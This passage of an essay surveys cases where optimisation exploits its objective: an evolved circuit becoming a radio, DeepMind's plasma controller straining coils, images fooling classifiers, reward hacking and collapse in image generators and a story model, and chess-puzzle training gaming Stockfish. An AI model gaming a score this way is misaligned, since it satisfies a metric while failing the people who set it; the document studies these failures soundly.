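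A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, and early experiments that rewarded only oscillation failed. Layzell therefore added a term that rewarded any output, even noise, to get the search started. This favoured circuits that amplified whatever signals reached them.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were picking up radio waves from nearby computers, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

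Layzell had foreseen one such signal, hum from the 50 Hz British mains supply, and chose the 60 Hz limit to exclude it. The radio waves got through because nobody had thought of them and because they looked steady while the computer measured them. A longer sample would probably have exposed the fluctuations but also slowed the search.

The real oscillators also had odd dependencies. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type could change the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the measuring oscilloscope as a connection to ground and failed without it. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn, who worked on NASA's evolved antenna, says that if researchers evolved circuits with a faulty power wire and then repaired the wire, many of the most promising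 circuits stopped working.

The radio exploited the test for an oscillator, and it would have been useless in a room without computers. Bird and Layzell still valued it for showing how new senses can arise. They knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor in a similar way. In 1958 Gordon Pask grew threads of iron between electrodes in a chemical solution, increasing the current when the device did what he wanted. After about half a day it could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

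They argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide beforehand which outside influences can reach a circuit. A programmer could include radio waves only after thinking of them. Because the physical circuit was open to influences nobody had chosen, the search could find and use a new sensor, even though the task was supposed to be done without one.

### Holding a plasma with the wrong coils

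Unlike Layzell's evolved radio, the fusion controller that Jonas Degrave and his colleagues at DeepMind trained did exactly what they had asked, on a real reactor, but the engineers still could not accept it.

Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) explains that the coils of a tokamak surround a doughnut-shaped vacuum and have to control the plasma's shape as well as its position. Engineers traditionally choose which combination of coils will control each quantity, such as the plasma's height or its electric current, then design and tune a feedback controller for each. DeepMind replaced these controllers with a single neural network that took in about 100 magnetic measurements and set 19 voltages about 10,000 times a second. Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check* gives the same rate.

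The physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years perfecting their controllers and doubted that a network could match them. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Martin Riedmiller recalls that the physicists were in awe when the network first held a plasma stable for two seconds. But they asked the team not to repeat the network's strategy, because it strained the machine by using coils meant for another purpose.

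The strategy counts as a discovery because the coils really did hold the plasma, which is the most important test for a claim about plasma control, and the specialists had not expected that to work. It did not depend on a fault in a simulator or a borrowed signal. However, the objective covered only the state of the plasma and set no limit on strain or wear on the machine. Two seconds of success is very little evidence about whether something will break after many more experiments.

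Nobody had written the limit down because engineers used to choose the coils. An engineer who knew that certain coils would strain the structure didn't choose them for the job, so the controller never needed a rule about it. DeepMind's network made that choice itself, without the engineers' knowledge.

Retraining the network without those coils was the safest fix and was easy to check. It also prevented gentle uses of the coils that the machine could have tolerated. A penalty for strain would have allowed such uses, but the team would have needed a reliable way to calculate the strain, and a mistake could have damaged the reactor. If engineers later build a tokamak with stronger supports, they will know that coils in those positions can help.

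### What a bracket has to survive

Mechanical engineers leave similar things unsaid when they give a part to topology optimisation. Unless someone adds more requirements, the calculation covers only the listed loads, which may not include those from people dropping the part, standing on it or bolting it on slightly crooked. It also leaves out how a workshop will make the part, and it omits fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under loads that the part could easily survive once. A technician may have to repair the part or inspect it for such cracks, which is difficult inside a tangle of thin struts. Merging parts, as NASA did in its optical bench, saves weight, but damage to one section can mean replacing the whole thing.

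NASA's mirror bracket for the EXCITE telescope shows how much one of these requirements can reduce a part's performance. A milling cutter has to reach every surface from outside, so the milled version could have no enclosed hollows or deep, narrow gaps. It weighed the same as the printed version, but its predicted vibration frequency was lower, which means it was about 30 per cent less stiff. If stiffness rose in proportion to the amount of metal, the milled bracket would have needed to weigh about 0.29 kilograms instead of 0.20 to be as stiff as the printed one.

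Both versions met the vibration target, so NASA had no reason to add that weight. By the calculation, restricting the design to milling only made it worse, but the milled bracket was stronger in tests.

An unexpected load can change both the shape and the weight a part needs. Suppose a rod 10 centimetres long and 1 centimetre square hangs from a rigid support and carries the heaviest weight it safely can. If the rod only has to withstand this downward pull, a straight rod is the lightest design. But if something also pulls the lower end sideways with a tenth of that force, the rod bends and its highest stress rises to seven times the safe limit.

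Making the rod 2 centimetres square would bring the stress back to the limit but quadruple the rod's weight. A thin diagonal brace from the lower end up to the support would do the same job while adding about 30 per cent to the original rod's weight, ignoring joints and buckling. Topology optimisation is good at finding braces like this, but only if an engineer has listed the sideways pull as a load.

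## What happens when taste is turned into a score?

An engineer who forgets a sideways load can add it to the list once someone points it out. It is much harder to write down what makes a picture or a chess puzzle good, so researchers often train a network on human examples or judgements and use its output as the score. Such a network is reliable only for the kinds of examples it learned from, and an optimiser can quickly start producing other kinds.

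### Images optimised against a classifier

The first experiments of this kind used classifiers, networks that label photographs. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, such as starfish and baseball. For each class, an evolutionary search kept the image that AlexNet had so far given the highest probability of belonging to that class.

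The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures. When the search changed each pixel separately, the images looked like television static, yet AlexNet was at least 99 per cent confident of the label for 45 classes. In other runs, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating shapes. Median confidence across all classes reached 88 per cent, but most people would still not have guessed the labels. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white.

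A classifier needs only the features that separate one class from the others. It estimates the probability of a label given an image, and that estimate doesn't depend on whether the image could have come from a camera. Among photographs, red stitching on white is good evidence of a baseball, and in the search, stitching alone was enough to get the baseball label.

Nguyen's team tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. With a network that read handwritten digits, 15 rounds of this made no difference, because the search found new fooling images each time. With a network trained on photographs, median confidence in the fooling images fell from 88 to 12 per cent. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the new class. People had bred these pictures using the same kind of small network that produced the fooling images, so the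 retrained network had at least partly learned to detect how the images were made.

A computer can find such images much faster by following the gradient. It repeats the step:

new x = x + η·∇s(x)

Here x lists the image's colour values and s(x) is the score, such as the classifier's output for "starfish". The gradient ∇s(x) gives the rate at which the score rises as each colour value increases, and η sets the step size. This is the same calculation used to train the network, except that the computer holds the network fixed and adjusts the image.

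A rough calculation shows why the result is usually noise. An image of 227 by 227 pixels has about 155,000 colour values. Suppose changing any one of them by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, can raise the score by only 0.0001. Changing all of them by 1 in the helpful direction raises it by about 15. If the scores of the other classes stay the same, the odds in favour of "starfish" rise by a factor of e¹⁵, or about 3 million, although nobody would notice the change to the image. The helpful direction often differs between neighbouring pixels, so many such steps build up a speckled pattern.

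*Feature Visualization* (2017) uses the same step to study what individual parts of a network respond to. The optimisation does not require the image to look natural, so researchers had to add that constraint, and the paper describes several ways to suppress the noise. Blurring the image after each step removes speckle but also weakens real edges. Shifting, turning or resizing it slightly before each step favours patterns that survive such changes. Using a second network that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to tell which details come from the network under study.

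Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka had met the problem in *Inceptionism* (2015), when they adjusted random noise to raise a neural network's score for "banana". This worked only when they also required neighbouring pixels to be similar, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells included muscular arms, probably because the network's training images never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. The arms revealed a mistake in what the network had learned.

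They also developed the method that became known as DeepDream. They chose a layer of the network and altered a photograph to strengthen whatever the layer already responded to in it, instead of naming a class. The objective is the sum of the squares of the layer's responses, and since the gradient of a² is 2a, the strongest responses get the largest push. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each step makes it look more like one, until a detailed bird appears. The network had trained mostly on animals, so skies filled with creatures such as a "pig-snail" and a "dog-fish".

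People liked these pictures for their own sake. According to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), DeepDream "grew into a small art movement". Nguyen and his co-authors entered some of their fooling images in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. An image that fails as a picture of a starfish can therefore still succeed as art. Optimised images were less successful as explanations. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations* (2020) reports that ordinary photographs helped people more in predicting how a network would respond.

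### Training image generators on people's votes

Today's image generators have learned from huge collections of pictures, so they produce natural-looking images before anyone optimises them for taste. Developers then show people pairs of images and train a reward model on their choices. It usually gives each image a score r and predicts the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

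If A scores 1 point more than B, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the votes as well as possible. The developers then train the generator to produce images that score higher, including images unlike any that people voted on. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes how this can lead to over-optimised images that people like less.

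The faults depend on the reward model. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), training on a popular reward model called HPSv2 kept raising the score, but at around step 160 the images collapsed into garish, oversaturated colour. Another reward model gradually made the images unnaturally dark. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which studies generators that fill in missing parts of pictures, HPSv2 led to glaring light and too much detail, while PickScore led to dim light, muted colours and simple compositions. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the generator added people to scenes without being asked to and drifted towards an anime style.

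Reward models trained on people's votes push generators towards different extremes, so these extremes probably don't reflect what most people want. Some of the disagreement may come from different voters, but opposite errors in brightness and colour suggest that much of it comes from quirks of the individual models. *Follow-Your-Preference++* got its best results by averaging several models' choices, which probably cancels some of the quirks.

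Averaging models' scores cannot correct an error that all the models share. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small image generator, using a preference model, an object detector, both together, and a network that checks whether an image fits its prompt. The preference model encouraged vivid colours, while the detector and the prompt-checking network encouraged plain scenes centred on a few objects. All four versions produced warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged bodies, including a human body with a bear's head.

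Hong's team tested the reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one faulty image and one correct one. The preference model scored the correct image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and a model of beauty did so in only 84. These scores had done little to discourage extra limbs. The team made a detector by using about 200 example images to refine the wording of a question to a vision-language model, and it chose the correct image in 161 pairs. Adding the detector to the preference score raised realism on a benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the beauty rating from 0.61 to 0.55.

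The training method can also magnify small errors in the scores. Many methods generate several images for one prompt, subtract the group's average score from each image's score and divide by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702 then become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same values that 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would produce. A meaningless difference of 0.001 therefore affects training as much as a difference of 0.3. *Pref-GRPO* compares images in pairs instead, which keeps the scores within a group farther apart.

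### Checklists and vetoes

The most thorough test of remedies dates from October 2026. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where visitors choose between images from two unnamed generators. They used this model to train two strong generators, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4. Another AI model then compared images from the trained and original generators on 1,000 prompts.

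| Score used in training | FLUX.2: wins against the original | Ideogram 4: wins against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 51% | 27% |
| Preference and requested content | 59% | 40% |
| Preference, requested content and limits on additions | 64% | 55% |

Training on preference alone hardly helped FLUX.2 and made Ideogram 4 much worse, even though it was also rewarded for legible text. For the second row, an AI model turned each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions about what the image should contain. This brought back missing objects but led the generator to overdo them. One prompt described children's toys appearing only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

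The third row adds questions about things that should not be in the image. Ban and colleagues used these only for prompts that had to be followed strictly. With a looser prompt, such as one for a country road in an Impressionist style, the person asking would probably not mind some flowers. When they applied the questions to every prompt, the generator sometimes also removed harmless background, leaving a flat white field.

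The team then looked through 205 of the trained FLUX.2's failures, found two recurring faults, and built detectors for both. Some images contained unrequested, garbled writing, and others were photorealistic instead of following the requested style. Rewarding the generator for passing the detectors produced a win rate of 53 per cent, while using them as a veto produced 63 per cent. The veto cancelled any positive preference reward for an image that failed a detector but added no reward for passing, so the generator could not raise its score merely by satisfying the detectors.

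With the veto, FLUX.2 did no better than the 64 per cent it had reached without detectors. Its text was cleaner and its images were more faithful, but it won less often on composition and style. Averaging the weights of the two trained versions gave 66 per cent.

In blind votes by Arena's visitors, the averaged FLUX.2 scored 69 rating points higher than the original, equivalent to winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, with a margin of error of 13 on its new rating. These are human judgements, so they are much better evidence than a rising reward. But Ban's team works for the company that runs Arena, and their preference model had learned from earlier votes on the site, so the result applies mainly to the tastes of its visitors.

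### When voters reward the wrong thing

A reward model can predict votes correctly and still train a generator toward the wrong goal. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated every image, though half were photographs of real people. The team compared the two photographs in each set, so that differences in generation quality could not affect the result. Participants tended to rank the person they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The effect was stronger when the question was about aesthetic preference.

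Mannering and colleagues used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard, in which attractive generated faces finished about 124 points ahead of less attractive real ones. In a separate test, the team edited 40 features of faces one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five preference models. Generators tuned on such scores produced younger and more feminine faces, and sometimes ignored explicit requests for unattractive ones.

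The voters may well have answered honestly, but their votes don't show whether they preferred the image or the person in it. If a casting director asks for an ordinary-looking face, the votes don't account for that requirement. Changing the question reduced the bias but did not remove it, so collecting more votes of the same kind would only measure the bias more accurately.

### The story that always reached a wedding

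*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus, passes on an account of a language model at OpenAI trained to produce text with positive sentiment. The model steered its stories towards wedding parties. The transitions usually made sense, but at least once it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

A wedding is a reasonable choice for a cheerful scene, but each story was scored separately, so a hundred stories that ended at a wedding could score as well as a hundred different ones. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it is only weak evidence about how often this happened, but the mechanism is well understood. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that maximising reward alone pushes a generator towards a single output, because sometimes producing the second-best output lowers the average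 reward.

### Chess puzzles that surprise an engine

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, documents such a collapse and the attempts to prevent it in much more detail. The team wanted positions with a single, surprising solution, and used the chess engine Stockfish to measure both uniqueness and surprise.

For uniqueness, let w be the engine's estimate of the chance of winning after a move. A position passes if:

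w(best move) − w(second-best move) ≥ 0.5

If the best move gives 0.9, no other move may give more than 0.4. If the solution is a forced checkmate, it must be the only one.

The measure of counter-intuitiveness treats a shallow search as a stand-in for a player's first impression and a deep search as a stand-in for the truth:

score = 0.8·D − 0.1·(M/9)

D measures how deeply Stockfish has to search before it first finds the solution. M is the value of any piece that the first move captures. Captures lower the score because they are among the first moves players look for. Taking a queen, worth nine points, lowers it by 0.1. A position needs a score of at least 0.1 to pass.

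Feng and colleagues chose these weights using 84 positions that they had sorted into surprising and unsurprising ones, then tested them on 41 more. On the new positions, the weighted score had an average precision of 0.74, compared with 0.38 for uniqueness alone. Average precision measures how well a score ranks the surprising positions above the others, and its maximum is 1. On about 36,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, the score had a correlation of 0.34 with difficulty but only 0.02 with popularity, so it is of some use for predicting how hard a puzzle is but almost none for predicting whether players will enjoy it.

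The team trained a network to write new chess positions as strings of characters, using 4.4 million Lichess puzzles taken from real games. About 99 per cent of the positions it generated were legal, but only 0.22 per cent passed both tests. The team then trained the network further with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a position that passed, 0 for any other legal position and −2 for an illegal one.

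After a few hundred steps the average reward jumped to nearly 1, because the network had found one qualifying puzzle and kept generating it. With further training, most of its positions became illegal. The team had already included a small bonus for unpredictable output. Increasing it prevented the collapse, but the average reward never rose above 0, and the boards filled with dense clusters of pieces because crowding the board was an easy way to make the output unpredictable.

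A KL penalty for departing from the network trained on Lichess puzzles made the positions look more like real games. The team also mixed about 100,000 good Lichess puzzles into the training. Even so, more than 30 per cent of the generated puzzles came to include extra pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. The team then stopped rewarding any position in which either side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with. This cut the share to about 5 per cent, but it also ruled out some positions that arise in real games, since a pawn that reaches the far side can become a second queen.

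To stop the repetition, the team rewarded a puzzle only if it differed enough from others the network had recently produced. At first they compared only the boards, roughly counting how many pieces one would have to change to turn one into another. The network learned to rearrange irrelevant pieces around the same winning idea. The final filter also compared the first move of each solution and rejected positions that were too predictable. When the team kept the filter but stopped training the network, the supply of new puzzles dwindled almost to nothing.

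With these changes, 2.5 per cent of the generated positions passed both tests, more than ten times the original rate. Of the Lichess puzzles, which Lichess had already selected for having one solution, 2.1 per cent pass. Nearly all of the improvement came from counter-intuitiveness, while the share of positions with a unique solution stayed at around 20 per cent. Some puzzles still exploited the engine by allowing the defender to give pointless checks, which delayed Stockfish's discovery of the solution without making the solution more interesting.

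### What chess experts thought

Eight strong players rated 40 puzzles, ten from each of four sources, on a scale from 0 to 3. They did not see the puzzles grouped by source.

| Source | Realism | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Booklet chosen by people from AI puzzles | 2.59 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| Reinforcement learning, chosen by score | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
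| Lichess | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

The puzzles chosen by score beat the Lichess puzzles on everything in the table except realism, where they came last. They did not beat the book puzzles on anything. Only the booklet beat the book puzzles on any measure, and its leads in creativity and counter-intuitiveness are small for a panel of eight. Experienced players had chosen the booklet's contents from the 50 highest-scoring puzzles for each theme, such as a sacrifice or a retreat that prepares an attack. The score was therefore useful for finding candidates, but the best results still needed human judges.

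Three well-known chess authors, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, reviewed the booklet for *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025). They all admired one puzzle, in which White leaves both rooks open to capture and then moves the queen down the edge of the board to a corner. The queen attacks from there while guarding against Black's checks. Sadler called the retreats very engine-like and tricky for people to spot.

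They thought some of the other puzzles were trivial or unrealistic, and that the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. Levitt said the endgame compositions were not yet at a prize-winning level. The three reviewers rarely agreed on their favourites. Avni and Levitt were not entirely independent judges, because Feng's team had taken examples and themes from their books. Their approval is good evidence that the system met the standards it was built on, but weaker evidence that other composers would agree. Still, the puzzles were better received than those of some earlier programs. In *Machine creativity*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2016) mentions that the grandmaster Pal Benko examined ten problems composed by a computer and concluded that none could be called artistic.

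### Looking for novelty within limits

The chess filter rewards a new puzzle only if it also scores well on the other measures. Ahmed Elgammal and his co-workers tried a similar balance in painting in 2017, with a method they called Creative Adversarial Networks. One network generated images. A second learned from about 80,000 paintings from the 15th to the 20th century to identify whether an image belonged with them and which of 25 styles it had.

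The generator's score rose when the second network classified an image as a painting but could not identify its style. Ideally, the network would give every style the same probability, 4 per cent. Random noise would fail because it would not pass as a painting, and a good imitation of Impressionism would fail because its style would be easy to identify. Most of the resulting images were abstract.

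People who saw the images thought a human artist had made them 53 per cent of the time. The figure was 85 per cent for a set of Abstract Expressionist paintings but only 41 per cent for works from the 2016 Art Basel fair, although people had made all of those too. The last figure suggests that the question is a poor test of quality. Many of the usual faults in generated images, such as duplicated limbs, also would not show in abstract ones. And an image can be hard to classify because it is a dull mixture of styles, so a classifier's uncertainty is only limited evidence of originality.

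Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, bred images using visitors' choices instead of a score. Visitors picked the images they liked from a set, and those became the parents of the next set. They could also continue from images that other people had bred. The site generated its images with the same kind of small network that Nguyen's team later used for their more regular fooling images, and people bred recognisable animals, faces and objects with it. The comparison is imperfect because the two projects ran for different lengths of time, but it suggests that the fooling images were unrecognisable because of AlexNet's score rather than the way they were drawn.

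Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, bred a picture of a car from another visitor's picture of an alien's face, after noticing that the eyes had moved down and begun to look like wheels. He and Brian Woolley later had a computer try to recreate finished Picbreeder images, scoring each attempt by how close it came to the target. It usually failed. A search for a car would have discarded the alien's face because it looked nothing like a car. Visitors kept it because they found it interesting. However, visitors' judgements are slow to collect, and people may tire of choosing long before a computer would stop.

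### Content selected by engagement

Social media platforms collect human choices on a far larger scale. They rank posts and videos partly by engagement, such as clicks, viewing time and comments. People who earn money from views have a reason to copy the most viewed posts and videos with small changes, so a platform and its contributors can together act rather like an evolutionary search. Engagement doesn't measure whether people are glad afterwards, so a toddler who keeps watching counts as much as a satisfied adult.

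In November 2017, the *New York Times* and the writer James Bridle drew attention to disturbing children's videos on YouTube. Some showed imitations of popular cartoon characters being hurt or frightened, including a version of Peppa Pig tortured by a dentist. Others kept recombining the same nursery songs, characters and popular search terms. Bridle argued that recommendations and advertising income encouraged such videos, though he could not tell which were made automatically, which by people copying a trend and which by people trying to shock. YouTube soon closed more than 50 channels.

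Kostantinos Papadamou and his co-workers later estimated that a viewer who started from search results suitable for a toddler and followed YouTube's recommendations at random had a 3.5 per cent chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten steps. This is good evidence that the recommendations sometimes led viewers to disturbing videos, but it does not show that the ranking caused anyone to make them.

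Image generators have since made this kind of production much cheaper. In 2024, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein described more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One genre combined Jesus with shrimp. Facebook showed some of these pages' images to people who did not follow them. One image had 40 million views. Some of the pages sent visitors to websites full of advertisements or tried to sell them products that did not exist.

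The profit motive and the platforms' part in spreading the images are therefore well documented, but the evidence that ranking by engagement made the content stranger is much weaker. DiResta and Goldstein chose pages because they posted AI-generated images, so their sample cannot show whether odd images did better than ordinary ones. Some of the comments may have come from fake accounts or people mocking the pictures. Shrimps may also have appeared because an image generator happened to produce them and a page owner posted the result without much thought. To separate these explanations, a platform could stop ranking some contributors' posts by engagement and compare what they made over the following months with what contributors under the usual ranking made.

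## Do people come to accept and learn from alien results?

Click counts don't show whether people stopped at an image because they admired it or because it revolted them. Even when people clearly dislike an output, they may be reacting to a fault in it, to its novelty, or to the fact that a machine made it. A fault needs correcting, but an idea that people dislike only because it is new may be worth studying.

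### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, but that their affinity suddenly drops when the likeness is very close. He called this drop the uncanny valley. Helliwell recalls two of Mori's examples in *The Aesthetics of AI Art*. A child adores a toy robot with blocky limbs, but a prosthetic hand that looks real becomes eerie when a handshake reveals that it is cold and limp.

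Mori drew his curve from examples like these, without measurements, but some later experiments support it. In 2016 Maya Mathur and David Reichling asked people to rate photographs of 80 real robots' faces. Likeability rose, fell and rose again as the faces became more humanlike, and how much money people entrusted to the robots in a game followed a similar but weaker pattern. In 2009 Shawn Steckenfinger and Asif Ghazanfar reported that five macaques spent less time looking at realistic computer-made monkey faces than at crude or real ones. Looking time is only an indirect sign of discomfort, but monkeys can't have learned this reaction from films about androids.

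Other results suggest that a close likeness is not enough to cause the drop. David Hanson, who builds humanoid robots, made a series of faces running from cartoonish to human, adjusted them to look attractive and found no valley. Jun'ichiro Seyama and Ruth Nagayama blended artificial faces gradually into photographs of people and found a clear drop only when they also gave the faces abnormal features, such as oversized eyes. These features looked most unpleasant on the most realistic faces. Jari Kätsyri and his co-workers reviewed the research in 2015 and found inconsistent support for Mori's curve, but better support for the idea that people dislike a mismatch, such as realistic skin around unrealistic eyes.

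Computer-made faces can also avoid the uncanny valley. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported that people could not tell faces generated by a neural network from photographs of real ones, and rated the generated faces slightly more trustworthy.

If mismatch is the cause, a photorealistic hand with six fingers disturbs people because everything else about it leads them to expect five. In that case they are reacting to a real error, at least when someone wanted an ordinary hand. But neither explanation applies to a Go move or an aircraft bracket, because these don't resemble a person.

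### Weird without being uncanny

Helliwell thinks the uncanny valley leaves out much of what people notice in AI art. She points out that a shapeless blob of photographic flesh is weirder than an extra finger, although it looks less human. She argues that such images are weird because they break norms by failing in ways a human artist would not.

The first part of Helliwell's argument comes from the philosopher Noël Carroll, who held that horror and comedy both depend on broken norms. This would explain why people laugh at a generated horse with too many legs and shudder at a body that melts into the background. She explains the second part by comparing bad pictures of cats. Medieval artists and children draw cats with the wrong proportions, but they usually include pointed ears, four legs and a tail. A failed picture from a network trained on cat photographs may have convincing fur and carpet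 but no recognisable head or legs. People draw the parts they consider essential to a cat, whereas the network's score depended on how closely the whole image resembled its training photographs.

Helliwell uses the philosopher Mark Windsor's definition of the uncanny, in which something seems to conflict with what is possible, and the resulting uncertainty makes a person anxious. A generated picture of a cat fused with the frog it is riding is weird but not uncanny, because it leaves nobody uncertain and may simply be funny. A picture of a crocheted cat with impossibly small stitches looks almost normal, but it can make people wonder whether the object exists. Helliwell calls it uncanny but not particularly weird. On this account, making an image stranger can make it less uncanny by removing the doubt.

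The distinction is convincing, though she supports it with examples and online comments rather than measured reactions. Her explanation of the failures is less convincing. She says these networks lack the capacity for a human-like scheme of a cat's parts, but newer generators fail much less often, though apparently nobody built such a scheme into them. She had to go back to an older version of the generator Stable Diffusion to get a plainly weird picture of a cat and a frog.

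Her account also covers only machines meant to produce convincing human-like work. It therefore excludes AlphaGo's move 37, which broke a norm but was not a failure, because the program's search was not meant to pass for a human player.

### The same picture with a different label

People may also dislike a work because of who or what they think made it. Researchers can measure this by showing everyone the same works and changing only the label.

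In 2009 Ulrich Kirk and his colleagues showed people abstract images, some labelled as coming from an art gallery and others as coming from a computer. People gave higher ratings to the images with the gallery label. In 2023 Lucas Bellaiche and his co-workers ran a similar experiment with 30 AI-made pictures, each labelled at random as the work of a person or of AI. People liked the pictures with the human label more and rated them higher for beauty, profundity and worth. The label affected ratings of profundity and worth more than ratings of liking and beauty. In the same year Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found a similar bias in six experiments with almost 3,000 people. People also found a work with a human label more creative when they compared it with one labelled as AI.

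The effect extends to writing. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave ordinary readers poems by famous poets and AI imitations of them. Readers rated a poem lower when told that a machine had written it. Without information about the author, they tended to prefer the imitations.

These experiments provide the evidence that was missing when Universal Music's chief executive guessed that nobody would want computer-generated dance tracks. Because the works were identical, the label must have caused the difference in ratings. A lower rating can still be reasonable. Someone who values a painting partly for the painter's effort or experience has good reason to value it less on learning that there was no painter, but this is hardly a reason to change their mind about whether the colours look good together.

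The bias can also shrink. Rebecca Chamberlain and her colleagues found in 2018 that people were less prejudiced against a robot's drawings after watching the robot make them. But none of these experiments tested how people respond to alien forms. Most of the works looked or read like human work, so a low rating of a picture labelled as AI doesn't show whether people would accept a bracket shaped like a bone.

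### When to trust a dislike

The physicists who asked DeepMind never to repeat its plasma control strategy were worried about strain on the machine, which engineers can check by calculation or measurement. A complaint that a game move is ugly or goes against all teaching gives people much less to check, though the teaching may rest on good reasons that nobody remembers.

Repeated exposure is another way to test whether people dislike something only because it is unfamiliar. The psychologist Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people tend to like things more after simply encountering them several times. Dislike of the unfamiliar should therefore fade, while dislike of a real fault may persist or grow. In 2013 Aaron Meskin and his co-workers showed students paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whom critics despise. The more often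 the students had seen a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it, but there was no such decline for the Millais paintings. The experiment was small and covered only two painters, but it suggests that familiarity can expose faults as well as remove prejudice. Exposure is a poor test of danger, however, because people also get used to real risks.

Markus Zijlstra learned from his discomfort with a naval Germany in Diplomacy that he valued consistency more than the program did. Shin Jin-seo's discomfort in his first game against KataGo seems to have misled him, and his reaction to a strange move may have hurt him more than the move itself. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that KataGo's first stone approached a corner from unusually far away. Shin thought this meant that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best ones, so he defended too much, then felt he had to make up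 for it and started a fight he could not win. Programs do choose such moves in a special mode for giving handicaps, but Morse said KataGo was not using it.

### Professional Go after 2016

Accepting a strange move is easier to measure than understanding it. Go is a good place to study both, because professionals' games are recorded and strong programs became available to everyone within about a year.

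Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They had reason to doubt that play would improve, since earlier research had found that even experts can miss a better option when a familiar one is available. For each move, they used KataGo to simulate 10,000 continuations and calculated:

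quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own choice a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move 49 per cent, the player scores 97. Each game also received a novelty score, which was 60 minus the number of the move at which it first departed from every earlier game in the database, so an earlier departure scored higher. The study covered only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players had learned most from AI there.

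The quality of human players' Go moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs were released in 2017. The moves also became more novel. The timing is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, since nothing else in the period had a comparable effect. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied 25,033 professional games and also found that moves improved after the programs appeared.

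The link between novelty and quality is less impressive than the title of Shin and colleagues' paper suggests. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows the quality of moves in percentage points of win rate, compared with ordinary moves before AI. The estimates are adjusted for the player and the move number.

| Type of move | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
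| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved more than other moves, but they started worse and were still slightly worse afterwards. At most one of the 60 moves in each game is new, so their extra improvement of about 0.5 points adds less than 0.01 to the average gain of about 0.6. New moves may have improved play in other ways, for example by leading to better positions, but this calculation does not show that they did.

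### Understanding or memory?

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of the players' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60 per cent also improved. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet players also improved between moves 21 and 50. Their replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's preferred moves improved too. When the team added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record, as if these games had come before 2016, human games still became more novel after that date.

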